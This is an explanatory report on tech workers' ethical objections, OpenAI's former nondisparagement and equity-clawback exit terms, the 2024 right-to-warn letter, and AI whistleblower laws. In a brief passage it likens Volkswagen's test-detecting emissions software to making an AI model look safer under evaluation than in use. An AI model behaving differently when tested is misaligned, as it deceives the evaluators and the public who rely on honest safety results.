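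An earlier paper, *Tech Worker Organizing* by Tan and co-authors (2023), gives professional identity a smaller role. It describes a shift between 2017 and 2022 from activism based on a socially minded professional identity to people organising as workers. It attributes the shift to organisers' growing networks and expertise rather than to the industry's downturn. A campaign may therefore begin because of professional identity and continue because of concerns about pay and job security.

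The opposing view is that professional identity aligns tech workers with their managers. Andrias describes this view in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* (2026), then argues against it. On this view, tech workers don't think of managers as opponents because they are well paid, see themselves as professionals and believe in their companies' missions. Only 1.3% of American workers in professional and technical services belong to a union, compared with about 6% across the private sector.

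*The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) traces part of this outlook to the "Californian Ideology", a belief in individual talent, enterprise and markets that two critics named in the 1990s. Someone who regards success as a personal achievement has little reason to organise. Protest without lasting organisation also has older precedents. In the 1960s and 1970s, a group called Computer People for Peace demonstrated against the Vietnam War at ACM conferences, but no American tech union succeeded in that period.

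The union figures and the interviews are both inconclusive. Andrias, a law professor at Columbia, points out that American employers can delay recognising a union for years and face only weak penalties for illegally dismissing organisers, so low membership doesn't prove that staff side with management. Sum and colleagues interviewed 44 people already organising at 28 workplaces. The interviewees can describe the obstacles they met, but the study has no comparison group of colleagues who never joined in.

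The two views may describe the same people. Jacobin's *Can Tech Workers Stop the Layoffs?* (2022), discussing research by the political scientist Sidney Rothstein, describes a works council that fought job cuts by arguing that the company needed skilled staff for its long-term profits. Colleagues who would have ignored a more traditional union pamphlet responded to this argument because it matched how they already thought about business. Staff at an AI company could likewise defend a safety test as something customers will pay for, but that argument is harder to make once managers decide that customers won't. At a company that promotes itself as careful, a researcher who believes in the mission will usually agree with her managers about testing, so it is unclear whether she is loyal to the mission or to her managers until the two conflict.

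There may also be less shared culture than either side assumes. None of the engineers working on AI whom Widder and colleagues interviewed called themselves organised or described a wider AI culture. They criticise Belfield for treating the community as a single body whose members all resemble the most privileged among them. But only one interviewee worked for a Big Tech company at the time, and the study didn't set out to recruit AI specialists. Belfield was mainly writing about corporate and academic laboratories in the United States and Europe, so his account could be right about them even if it is wrong about almost everyone else who builds AI systems.

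### Holding a concern

Ethical concerns are common among developers. In mid-2024, Miklian and Hoelscher surveyed 421 software developers in and around Silicon Valley by smartphone. About 80% agreed that developers face ethical issues in their work. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, and 78% thought that technology could unintentionally undermine civil liberties, fair elections and the like.

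These views seem more closely tied to occupation than to politics. Liberals and conservatives reported ethical dilemmas at similar rates, and Miklian and Hoelscher suggest that tech workers may share a core set of beliefs. Centrists differed, with more than half neutral or unsure whether technology influences democracy. The survey didn't use a random sample or compare tech workers with people in other occupations, so it can't show that working in software causes the concern.

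Software workers often describe their professional standards in terms of the quality of their work. Berliner Gazette's *Tech Workers Against Big Tech?* draws on interviews in which most workers said that making useful tools for other people was one of their biggest motivations, and linked this to an ethos of writing good code. One of Widder and colleagues' interviewees called software quality "the core of ethics", arguing that a company can't honestly sell an unreliable product. Such standards could support practices like pre-release testing, because a researcher can see skipping a test as bad workmanship without having any particular view about catastrophic risk.

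### Voicing it

Far fewer developers expect to act on their concerns. Miklian and Hoelscher asked respondents what they would do under pressure to restrict certain human freedoms, for example by building a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. Seventy-four per cent said they would build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue. More than half of the sample had regretted a project, so at least 24% of respondents had felt regret and also said they would comply.

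The share who would really object may be below 26%, because the question was hypothetical and people tend to describe themselves as braver than they are. But some of the 74% may have seen nothing wrong with building the feature, since one that could be used for surveillance may also have a legitimate use. The 26% also combines people who would refuse with people who would only tell a manager.

Some developers stay silent because they fear for their jobs. In IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), Andrew Duca, the founder of a tax software company, says developers worry more than they used to about finding another job. Widder and colleagues' participants mentioned dependants, medical conditions and work visas that would force them to leave the country if they didn't quickly find a new employer. Some also found it harder to object when their boss was friendly.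 One said that working remotely had helped, because he cared less about his manager's opinion.

Professional standards could still matter if reminding people of them made them more likely to object. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested this with 63 software engineering students and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined joining a fictional company as lead developer. About half, chosen at random, learned that the company's culture rested on the ACM code and received a short version with a link to the full text. The others learned only that the company had strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 dilemmas, choosing between two actions or answering that they were unsure.

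The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 answers, for students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which diesel cars met pollution limits only when their software detected an official test. Of the 49 professionals who had received the code, 21 said they would write this kind of software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not received it. (The published counts label the two options A and B, and the students' results fit only if A meant writing the software.) An AI researcher would face a similar choice if a manager asked her to make a model look safer under evaluation than it is in use.

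These groups are small, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the code's effect on that answer runs from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 24. That makes a large benefit unlikely but doesn't exclude a modest one. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal. Only 39 of the 105 professionals had known beforehand that the ACM had a code, so for most of them it can hardly have been part of their professional identity. Nobody's job was at stake. Still, 100 of the 105 thought ethical behaviour was definitely or probably important for success in an organisation, and 42 of them chose to write the software.

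Students who knew about a real scandal did answer differently. When asked whether they recognised any news stories, 19 students mentioned the Volkswagen case. None of them would have written the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have (p = 0.013). McNamara and colleagues suggest that well-known cases may influence developers more than a code does. But this comparison wasn't randomised, and students who follow such news may have been more careful to begin with.

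### Changing the product

None of these studies measures whether professional identity changes a product. The furthest effect they measure is on employees speaking up, where Tan and colleagues link social activism to later labour activism. McNamara and colleagues' experiment gives no sign that a professional code leads individuals to do even that. Volkswagen's software engineers did raise their concerns with management but didn't go to the authorities, and one estimate attributes 59 early deaths in the United States alone to the extra pollution.

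Most of the evidence on what happens after someone objects comes from case histories. Boag and colleagues (2022) describe three successful campaigns by tech workers, drawn from an archive of collective actions. Because these cases were chosen for their success, they can't show how often campaigns succeed. Widder and colleagues ran an open survey for 87 days in 2022, received 115 responses from people who had had ethical concerns about their work, and interviewed 21 of them. People chose to take part, so the results can't give a success rate either, but they include many failures.

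Concerns were easier to resolve when they threatened less of the employer's business. An engineer who found a possible fault in safety simulations for cranes got an immediate investigation, because recent accidents had already made everyone nervous. The fault turned out to be a data entry error. The same engineer also worked on insurance software that rounded off the location of properties, which he thought would wrongly deny some people cover. He suggested adding a "maybe" answer for properties near a boundary. The client didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. An engineer at a payday lender didn't think he could raise his concern, since it amounted to asking the founders to close the company.

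AI safety concerns probably vary in the same way. A company has its own reasons to fix a model that gives customers dangerous advice. Delaying a launch by two weeks has some commercial downside, and a researcher who thinks the company shouldn't train the model at all is questioning its whole business.

Some people had more success when they left ethics out of the conversation. A machine-learning researcher worried that a face-identification system would be used for surveillance, and persuaded his managers to build one that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. He told them the team was too short-staffed to build the more ambitious version.

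Employees who work full-time on ethics face a related pressure to express their concerns in a form the company recognises. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) note that critics have dismissed corporate ethics programmes as "ethics theater", meaning that companies exaggerate their interest in fair systems. Widder (2024), in *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor*, draws on interviews to argue that quantitative practices, such as standard documents reporting a model's measured performance, have made AI ethics look legitimate while marginalising people's own experience of harm. A safety researcher may therefore find it easier to get a concern recognised with a failed test score than with only a well-founded suspicion.

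Refusing sometimes worked. One engineer wouldn't rush out an update to hospital software because it would put patients at risk. He told his manager to write him up or fire him, and management reconsidered. Others had to resign, and the result then depended largely on whether the employer could replace them. One believed his project had probably ended when he left, since nobody else on it could deploy the software. Another turned down a contract on ethical grounds, and the company hired someone else. He thought afterwards that it might have been more ethical to take the job and do it badly.

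## How did OpenAI's exit agreements restrain former staff, and what ended them?

Until May 2024, most people who left OpenAI signed away the freedom to tell people why, including any concerns about safety testing, because refusing put equity they had already earned at risk. OpenAI dropped the terms within a week of the first detailed press report, without an order from any court or regulator. It says it never cancelled anyone's equity.

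### What a departing employee signed

OpenAI is a private company, so its staff can't sell their stake on a stock exchange as Google's can. They received much of their pay as units in a holding structure for employee equity, under the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023). Employees earned, or vested, a quarter of a grant after one year and the rest monthly over the next three years.

Employees who left OpenAI had to sign a general release of claims within 60 days, or their vested units would fall to zero. A general release is normally a promise not to sue over past events, so a new recruit reading that term would have had little reason to expect more. But the release had to be in a form acceptable to the company, and the one OpenAI used went well beyond that.

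The exit papers from OpenAI (2024), which the American news site Vox published, consist of a letter and a release. In the letter, OpenAI repeated the 60-day condition. The release itself lapsed after seven days, and an employee who missed that deadline would have needed OpenAI to accept another one. By signing, the employee promised:

- to give up almost every legal claim against OpenAI up to that date, including claims about whistleblowing;
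- not to make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI, its officers, its staff or its investors in a way calculated to harm its reputation;
- not to interfere with OpenAI's relationships with employees, suppliers or investors;
- to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser and immediate family, and to answer for it if one of them talked;
- to settle disputes by arbitration in San Francisco instead of before a judge or jury.

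In exchange, OpenAI let the employee keep the vested units and offered nothing else. If it later proved a breach, it could take back the units and claim unlimited damages, plus its legal fees.

The nondisparagement agreement banned criticism of OpenAI with no end date and no exception for true statements or public facts. The secrecy clause strengthened the ban, because people who had signed couldn't warn colleagues who were about to leave or explain why they weren't criticizing the company.

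Vox reported that when one employee asked for two more weeks to review the papers, an OpenAI representative replied that not signing could affect their equity and that the company was just doing things by the book. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity in this way was "egregious and unusual".

### What refusal could cost

OpenAI could also make the units nearly worthless without cancelling them, by keeping their owners from selling while the company stayed private. Vox found that when one former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped saying it could cancel his units and instead said he would be shut out of future tender offers, the arranged sales in which employees of a private company can sell shares to investors. Under the Aestas agreement, the manager, an OpenAI entity, chose who could take part in those sales, and nobody could transfer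 units without the company's consent.

Vox also reported that OpenAI could cancel the vested units of anyone it dismissed. The Aestas agreement was narrower, allowing cancellation chiefly where the company found "Cause" or decided in good faith that keeping the person as a member would be materially adverse to its interests. A company could still stretch the second ground to cover a prominent critic.

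OpenAI told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

OpenAI's ban on criticism was older than its threat to former staff's equity. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the equity provision dated from 2019. A commenter on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post co-written by the researcher Adam Scholl, recalled a nondisparagement clause from working at OpenAI in 2017, when it was still only a non-profit and had no equity to threaten.

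### How the terms became public

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI for two years and left in April 2024, having lost confidence that the company would handle powerful AI responsibly. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong, an online forum popular with researchers, funders and organisations focused on severe harm from advanced AI, that he had not signed the exit agreement. He put the equity at stake at about 85% of his family's net worth. Press estimates of its value ranged from about $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by the whistleblower support organisation AIWI. Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise the company but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say.

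At least three former employees besides Kokotajlo later said the exit terms didn't bind them, either because they had refused to sign or because OpenAI had never offered them the agreement. But Kokotajlo said publicly what refusing might cost, and his comment spread widely.

Kelsey Piper's Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024) described the agreements on 17 May. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours, according to AIWI. The next day Sam Altman, the chief executive, posted an apology, writing that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and never would, and that he hadn't known about the provision but should have.

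Piper's second article, on 22 May, made it harder to accept that Altman hadn't known about the clauses. He had signed the 2023 equity agreement, and Kwon had signed the letter containing the 60-day condition. Vox asked how the clauses had got there without Altman's knowledge, and OpenAI didn't answer directly. Altman could have missed one clause in an agreement of more than 50 pages, but it is much less likely that nobody in management knew, since OpenAI's representatives were quoting the condition to departing staff. Kwon said that his team had noticed the problem about a month before.

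Altman and other executives answered questions about the contract at a staff meeting that Wednesday. On Thursday 23 May, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that OpenAI was releasing most of its former employees from the clause. In a memo seen by CNBC, OpenAI promised not to cancel anyone's vested units, whether or not they had signed. If OpenAI's account is right, Kokotajlo risked his equity but didn't lose it. The company also removed the clause from its standard exit papers. It made an exception for mutual agreements, in which OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the person leaving.

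The concession came much faster than anything the DeepMind petitioners won, probably because every OpenAI employee with vested units would one day be given the same exit papers, so even those who thought the company was safe had reason to be angry. OpenAI also gave up little, since it says it had never used the power.

### Would the terms have held up?

Under general contract law, each side has to give something. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, an online forum thread, one commenter argued that the terms were unenforceable because OpenAI had promised nothing new in return for silence, and because nobody can agree in advance to terms they haven't seen. The commenter hadn't read the contracts and warned that California law might be different. The release supports the first argument, since the only payment it lists is units the employee had already earned.

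OpenAI could have replied that the employee never owned the units outright, because she had accepted the release condition with the grant. She had also confirmed in the release that she was signing voluntarily and had either consulted a lawyer or chosen not to. This reply is weak because the condition mentioned releasing claims but not staying silent.

Labour law also gave departing employees some protection. Since 2022, California has required nondisparagement terms in separation agreements to state that the employee may discuss unlawful acts in the workplace. OpenAI's release had an exception for sexual harassment but not this broader one. In 2023 the federal labour board ruled that employers can't offer ordinary staff severance agreements with broad bans on criticism, though OpenAI's release did include a generally worded exception for rights under the law behind that ruling. Neither rule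 clearly protects a researcher who says that a lawful product is dangerous.

Others questioned whether the terms would hold. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, saw "some chance" that a company would fail if it tried to enforce such terms against a genuine whistleblower. Beth Barnes, head of research at the outside evaluator METR, had signed the release when she left OpenAI, and wrote that lawyers had since told her it was unlikely to be enforceable.

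A weak clause could still deter people, because OpenAI could block a sale of units without going to court first, leaving the former employee to start an arbitration. Suppose a former employee has $2 million in vested units and her lawyer gives OpenAI a one-in-ten chance of winning. If OpenAI acts against her, her expected loss is $200,000, plus any legal costs she has to pay. Even if she thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that it would act, her expected loss is $20,000. Most people would drop a blog post that would probably earn them nothing rather than take that risk.

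### The complaint to the securities regulator

In June 2024, after OpenAI announced the changes, one or more anonymous whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Their lawyers followed up with a letter dated 1 July, which The Washington Post's *OpenAI illegally stopped staff from sharing dangers, whistleblowers say* made public. They wanted the SEC to investigate the old agreements and check the company's efforts to fix them. The SEC has a rule against using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible breaches of securities law.

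Whistleblower Network News' *OpenAI Whistleblowers File Complaint with SEC on Illegal NDAs* reports an allegation that OpenAI's nondisparagement clauses made no exception for disclosures to the SEC. The release that Vox published doesn't quite match this allegation, because it allowed former staff to give information to any state or federal agency. But Vox published three versions of the exit papers, and the complaint may have concerned others.

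The complaint looks stronger on whistleblower payments. Anyone who signed the release gave up any payment for helping an agency, and the SEC relies on such payments to attract informants. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to over 444 whistleblowers since 2012. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 for separation agreements that made departing staff waive these awards.

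Stephen Kohn, a lawyer for the whistleblowers, told the Post that the SEC had responded, but the newspaper couldn't establish whether the agency had opened an investigation. AIWI's account, which runs into 2026, records no public action by the SEC. It also records a July 2024 letter in which five senators asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI had removed any terms that could penalise staff for raising concerns.

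### Silence without enforcement

*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreement. The estimate is based on an incomplete list of former staff and may be too high, since OpenAI evidently didn't offer the agreement to everyone. More troublingly, several of these people were working on AI policy or safety evaluations, some in senior posts, where others relied on them to judge OpenAI fairly. Outsiders couldn't tell whether former employees who stayed silent were satisfied with the company or bound by the agreement.

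Barnes was one of the people this worry concerned. She wrote that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions, and that she had assumed the clause didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought having signed probably had some effect, because she wanted companies to trust her to keep her word. But she thought researchers were restrained more by confidentiality agreements, a company's informal power to make life harder for a critic's colleagues, and the wish to be a neutral expert. Jacob Hilton, another former OpenAI researcher who had signed, added that people who work on evaluations already have good reasons not to attack particular companies. Both had an interest in playing the problem down, but they also had firsthand experience of being bound by the agreements.

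Barnes's point about confidentiality means that ending the agreements could achieve only so much. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on the control of highly capable AI. Only insiders could know whether the team got it, and a former member who revealed the figures would risk breaking the confidentiality agreement she signed when she was hired. Kokotajlo was still bound by his after he refused to sign the exit papers. The nondisparagement clause also restrained what former staff could say about public facts. Once free of it, a former insider can compare a published safety policy with a press report and explain that the company appears to have broken its promise, which would have put her equity at risk under the clause. OpenAI had asked the few people who could make that judgement with authority to sign.

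Scholl and his co-writer borrowed the idea of a warrant canary to help readers interpret former staff's silence. A warrant canary is a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If the statement disappears, readers can guess that an order has arrived. Similarly, former OpenAI staff who were free to criticise the company would say so, and readers could guess that those who stayed silent might not be free to. When they counted, only five people had publicly reported being released, and another seven had said the terms didn't bind them.

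That low number probably doesn't mean that OpenAI broke its promise. Piper replied in the comments that about half a dozen former employees she knew had all been released, and that nobody had told her they hadn't been. People who left before 2019 often had to ask for their release. One of them said they had kept quiet at first because OpenAI had lifted the ban on criticism but not the duty to keep the agreement secret, so they couldn't say they had been released until the company gave permission. Barnes noted that her release came by email, although the contract could only be changed in a document signed by both sides.

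### Exit terms at other companies

Anthropic used similar terms. After a public discussion in July 2024, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that it had been removing nondisparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since 1 June. He added that people who had signed could say so and that Anthropic wouldn't enforce the terms. Piper thought that Anthropic's own leaders, several of whom had come from OpenAI, were probably still under mutual agreements with OpenAI.

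Google DeepMind's terms lasted longer than OpenAI's, as Sofia Liguori's resignation in October 2026 showed. Recruits could at least read DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism before accepting the job, whereas OpenAI presented its ban when staff left.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index scores companies on whether they have said that such contracts can't stop an employee from reporting a safety problem. The scores below are from the edition that AIWI dates to January 2026.

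| Company | Known nondisparagement terms | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dropped from standard severance terms from June 2024 | 10 |
| OpenAI | Dropped from standard exit papers in May 2024; mutual agreements remain | 7 |
| Google | Lifelong ban in DeepMind's researcher contract as of October 2026 | 7 |
| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba | No safety exception disclosed | 0 |

Google's score of 7 illustrates the measure's limit, since a company can score well by exempting safety reports and still forbid former staff to criticise it in public.

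OpenAI's retreat was also voluntary. Bullock and Arnold point out that its promise did not change the law, so any AI company could still offer the same contract. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in May 2025, would stop companies from using contracts to waive the rights it creates. But those rights cover reports to the government or inside the company, so the bill would probably not protect a former researcher who took her concerns to a newspaper.

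## What did the right-to-warn letter ask for, and what has followed?

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). It asked AI companies to let staff warn people outside the company about dangerous technology. Less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had released most of its former staff from their promise not to criticise it.

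Since the letter, OpenAI has published its policy on raising concerns, and Anthropic has promised that no nondisparagement clause will stop anyone from speaking publicly about safety. No company is known to have accepted the signatories' boldest request, which was to protect employees who make confidential information public after other routes have failed. California has given some safety staff legal protection, while a broader federal bill was still pending in November 2026.

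### Who signed

Eleven of the signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names, and the six who stayed anonymous were all from OpenAI. Four of those six still worked there, and no current OpenAI employee signed openly. Their caution was understandable, since the company had only just dropped exit terms that threatened vested equity. But readers couldn't judge how much the anonymous signatories knew.

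Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee of OpenAI or DeepMind to sign the letter by name. According to AIWI, he still works at DeepMind and leads a team that studies the inner workings of AI models, so signing didn't end his career. DeepMind may have found the letter easy to tolerate because it mostly reflected anger at OpenAI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, organised the letter with Daniel Ziegler, an engineer who had left the company in 2021. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, represented the group for free. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in AI, endorsed it.

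### Dangerous but legal

The signatories argued that AI companies knew far more than anyone else about the risks of their systems and had only weak duties to tell governments and none to tell the public. They said employees could supply this information, but confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the company, which might be ignoring the problem.

Most whistleblower law covers only reports of illegal acts. California's main whistleblower statute, for example, protects an employee who reports what she reasonably believes is a breach of the law. In June 2024 no American law limited how dangerous a model a company could release, so an employee with alarming test results might have had no breach to report.

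Bullock and Arnold expect this to keep happening, because law lags behind new technology. Their example is Napster, a file-sharing service that opened in 1999, when no one was sure whether it was legal. By the time the courts had decided, other services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court didn't settle whether those were legal until 2005.

Some American workers already have wider protection. Federal employees can report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law, and railway workers can report hazardous conditions. The signatories thought AI staff needed something similar.

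The signatories slightly overstated the gap in whistleblower protection. Since 2022 New York has protected private-sector employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. British law has protected workers who report a danger to someone's health or safety since 1999, so DeepMind's London staff were better protected than most of the signatories. But OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, and the signatories were right about California law.

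### What companies did about the four principles

The signatories asked companies not to make or enforce agreements that ban criticism over risks, and not to punish critics by interfering with equity they had already earned. OpenAI and Anthropic had already begun dropping such terms, so the letter can't have caused either decision, though it may have made them harder to reverse. In October 2024 Anthropic added to its scaling policy a promise that no nondisparagement clause would stop anyone from publicly raising safety concerns. Google DeepMind's lifelong ban was still in place two years later.

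The second principle called for a "verifiably anonymous" way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise. "Verifiably" matters because employees may not use a hotline if they have only the company's word that it is anonymous.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, replied that the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate was crucial. She pointed to a 24-hour anonymous hotline for staff, which had opened in April, before the letter. Google didn't respond to reporters. In October 2024 OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy, which bans retaliation and confirms that staff may report to government agencies. OpenAI said it had long had the policy, so the letter may have led only to its publication. In January 2026, according to AIWI, OpenAI was still the only major AI company to have published its full whistleblowing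 policy. Anthropic had described its own and promised to publish it.

AIWI also found weaknesses in OpenAI's policy. The ban on retaliation may be a voluntary promise that employees can't enforce. It's unclear how independent complaint handlers are of executives, lawyers and human resources, and the company might claim legal privilege over an investigation to keep the findings out of court. AIWI records no company that gave staff a way to take complaints to an independent expert organisation, outside management's control.

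The third principle was a culture of open criticism, in which staff could raise concerns with the public as well as with the board and regulators. Outsiders can't easily check whether a company has such a culture. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If the report is right, employees could speak up, but their warnings made no difference. The principle wouldn't have helped them, because it would oblige companies to allow criticism but not to act on it.

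The fourth and most demanding principle asked companies to promise not to retaliate against staff who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other processes had failed. The signatories accepted that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. Until then, staff could go straight to the public, which would have given companies a good reason to build the process quickly.

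AIWI records no company that accepted this. Companies still dismiss people for mishandling confidential information, as OpenAI did with three employees in October 2026.

Juliette Powell, who teaches the ethics of AI at New York University, told TechRepublic that employees' open letters don't amount to much without public support. She thought big technology companies were about as unlikely to accept and enforce such terms as software engineers were to be held responsible for their work the way structural engineers are. She was right about the letter's fourth principle but too pessimistic about the first, although OpenAI made its main concession before the letter.

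### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reason to resist a broad right to disclose. Bullock and Arnold warn that a whistleblower law written too loosely could let disgruntled employees hand technical secrets to competitors without punishment. Disclosure could also weaken security, since an employee who publishes evidence that a model can plan cyberattacks may show criminals how to get past its safeguards.

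The signatories tried to meet this objection in the letter. They asked for a culture of open criticism only as long as trade secrets were "appropriately" protected. In the fourth principle, they accepted that people should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should use an adequate internal process first.

This answer works well for many warnings. A researcher can reveal that her company has cut a safety test from two weeks to an afternoon without explaining how it trained the model. It works less well when the company denies the claim and she needs internal documents to prove it. Under the fourth principle, she would decide for herself whether the earlier processes had failed and how much the public needed to know, and she could not undo a mistaken disclosure.

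Reporting to an official in confidence avoids most of this risk. Congress accepted this reasoning for illegal conduct in the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. The Act protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An employee who reports a lawful danger can't rely on the Act and could be sued, so the gap the signatories described exists in trade secrets law as well.

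### The law since the letter

The signatories had more success with legislators. AIWI notes that experts convened by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, cited the letter's proposals in a report that shaped SB 53, the state's law on the most capable AI models. But SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill, already had whistleblower provisions, so the letter probably strengthened an existing idea. In September 2024 William Saunders, a signatory, told a US Senate hearing that AI staff urgently needed better protection, and the first federal bill followed eight months later.

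| Law | Who is covered? | What may they report? | To whom? | What can they win? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Staff of frontier AI developers who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a covered colleague who can investigate | A court order against retaliation, and legal fees |
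| New York's general whistleblower law, alongside the RAISE Act | Current and former employees and some contractors, in any industry | A breach of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees and sometimes punitive damages |
| The EU's AI Act and Whistleblower Directive, combined since August 2026 | Workers, former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel, a national authority or the EU's AI Office, and in some cases the public | Compensation, and interim relief while a case runs |
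| The US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, not yet passed | Current and former employees and contractors of any employer | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone at the company with power to act | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages and legal fees |

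SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It also requires large developers to give covered staff an anonymous internal channel, update the person who reported a concern every month, and pass reports to officers and directors at least quarterly. The law includes much of the process for reaching the board that the signatories had asked for, but it doesn't require verifiable anonymity. Software engineers with no responsibility for safety incidents aren't covered.

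New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It has no whistleblower section, so AI staff there rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) singles out New York as the exception among states, most of which protect only reports of illegal conduct. The RAISE Act still helps because it gives developers duties, such as reporting safety incidents, and staff can report violations of those duties.

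Like California's older statute, the European rules protect reports of illegal conduct, but European law makes more conduct illegal. The AI Act requires companies that make the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to the public. The directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules without breaking their letter. An employee who meets its conditions can lawfully disclose trade secrets. But the directive works through the national law of member states, so a researcher in San Francisco could send a report to the AI Office and still have trouble enforcing any protection against her American employer.

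The federal bill comes closest to addressing the signatories' central argument. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. The bill would let an employee report a danger without identifying a broken law, and would stop the company from using a contract to take that right away or force her into arbitration. It would ban retaliation after employment as well as during it, so a company probably couldn't exclude a former employee from a share sale for going to a regulator. Unlike the securities regulator's programme, it wouldn't pay people for reporting.

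The bill has broad support but has not passed. The Senate sent it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to a press release from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), Grassley then tried in late September to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending when that article appeared on 5 November.

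Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will then control both chambers. The bill has sponsors from both parties, so the change may not hurt it, but new committee chairs will have their own priorities.

Another proposal could affect the whistleblower rights Californian staff already have. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill introduced in July 2026, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. If that included the whistleblower provisions of California's SB 53, staff would depend on whatever Congress put in their place.

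### Proving retaliation

A right to report gives employees little protection if the company can dismiss them and give another reason. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee. She denies the accusation, and outsiders have no way of knowing who is right.

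SB 53 and the federal bill both deal with this by shifting the burden of proof. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway. This helps only if her original complaint qualified for protection, and an objection to a product launch may not meet SB 53's high threshold.

### One release decision under each law

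Bullock and Arnold imagine a company rushing to match its rivals' latest models. Its tests show that the new model, with a little trickery, will plan and carry out cyberattacks that could cause tens of millions of dollars in damage and cripple critical infrastructure. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and releases the model. In Bullock and Arnold's version, it also misrepresents its test results, which might now break SB 53. Suppose instead that it describes the tests honestly and follows its published safety policy. One researcher thinks the release is reckless, but it breaks no American law. She sends the results in confidence to a federal agency, and the company fires her.

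If she works in California, the older state law doesn't help, because she isn't reporting a breach. SB 53 covers employees like her, whose job is to assess risk, but the danger may be too small, since $50 million in damage is a twentieth of the threshold. She would have a better case if she reasonably believed that an attack on a power grid or hospital could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. But even then, SB 53 applies to a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If she fears that criminals would direct the model step by step, she is probably unprotected.

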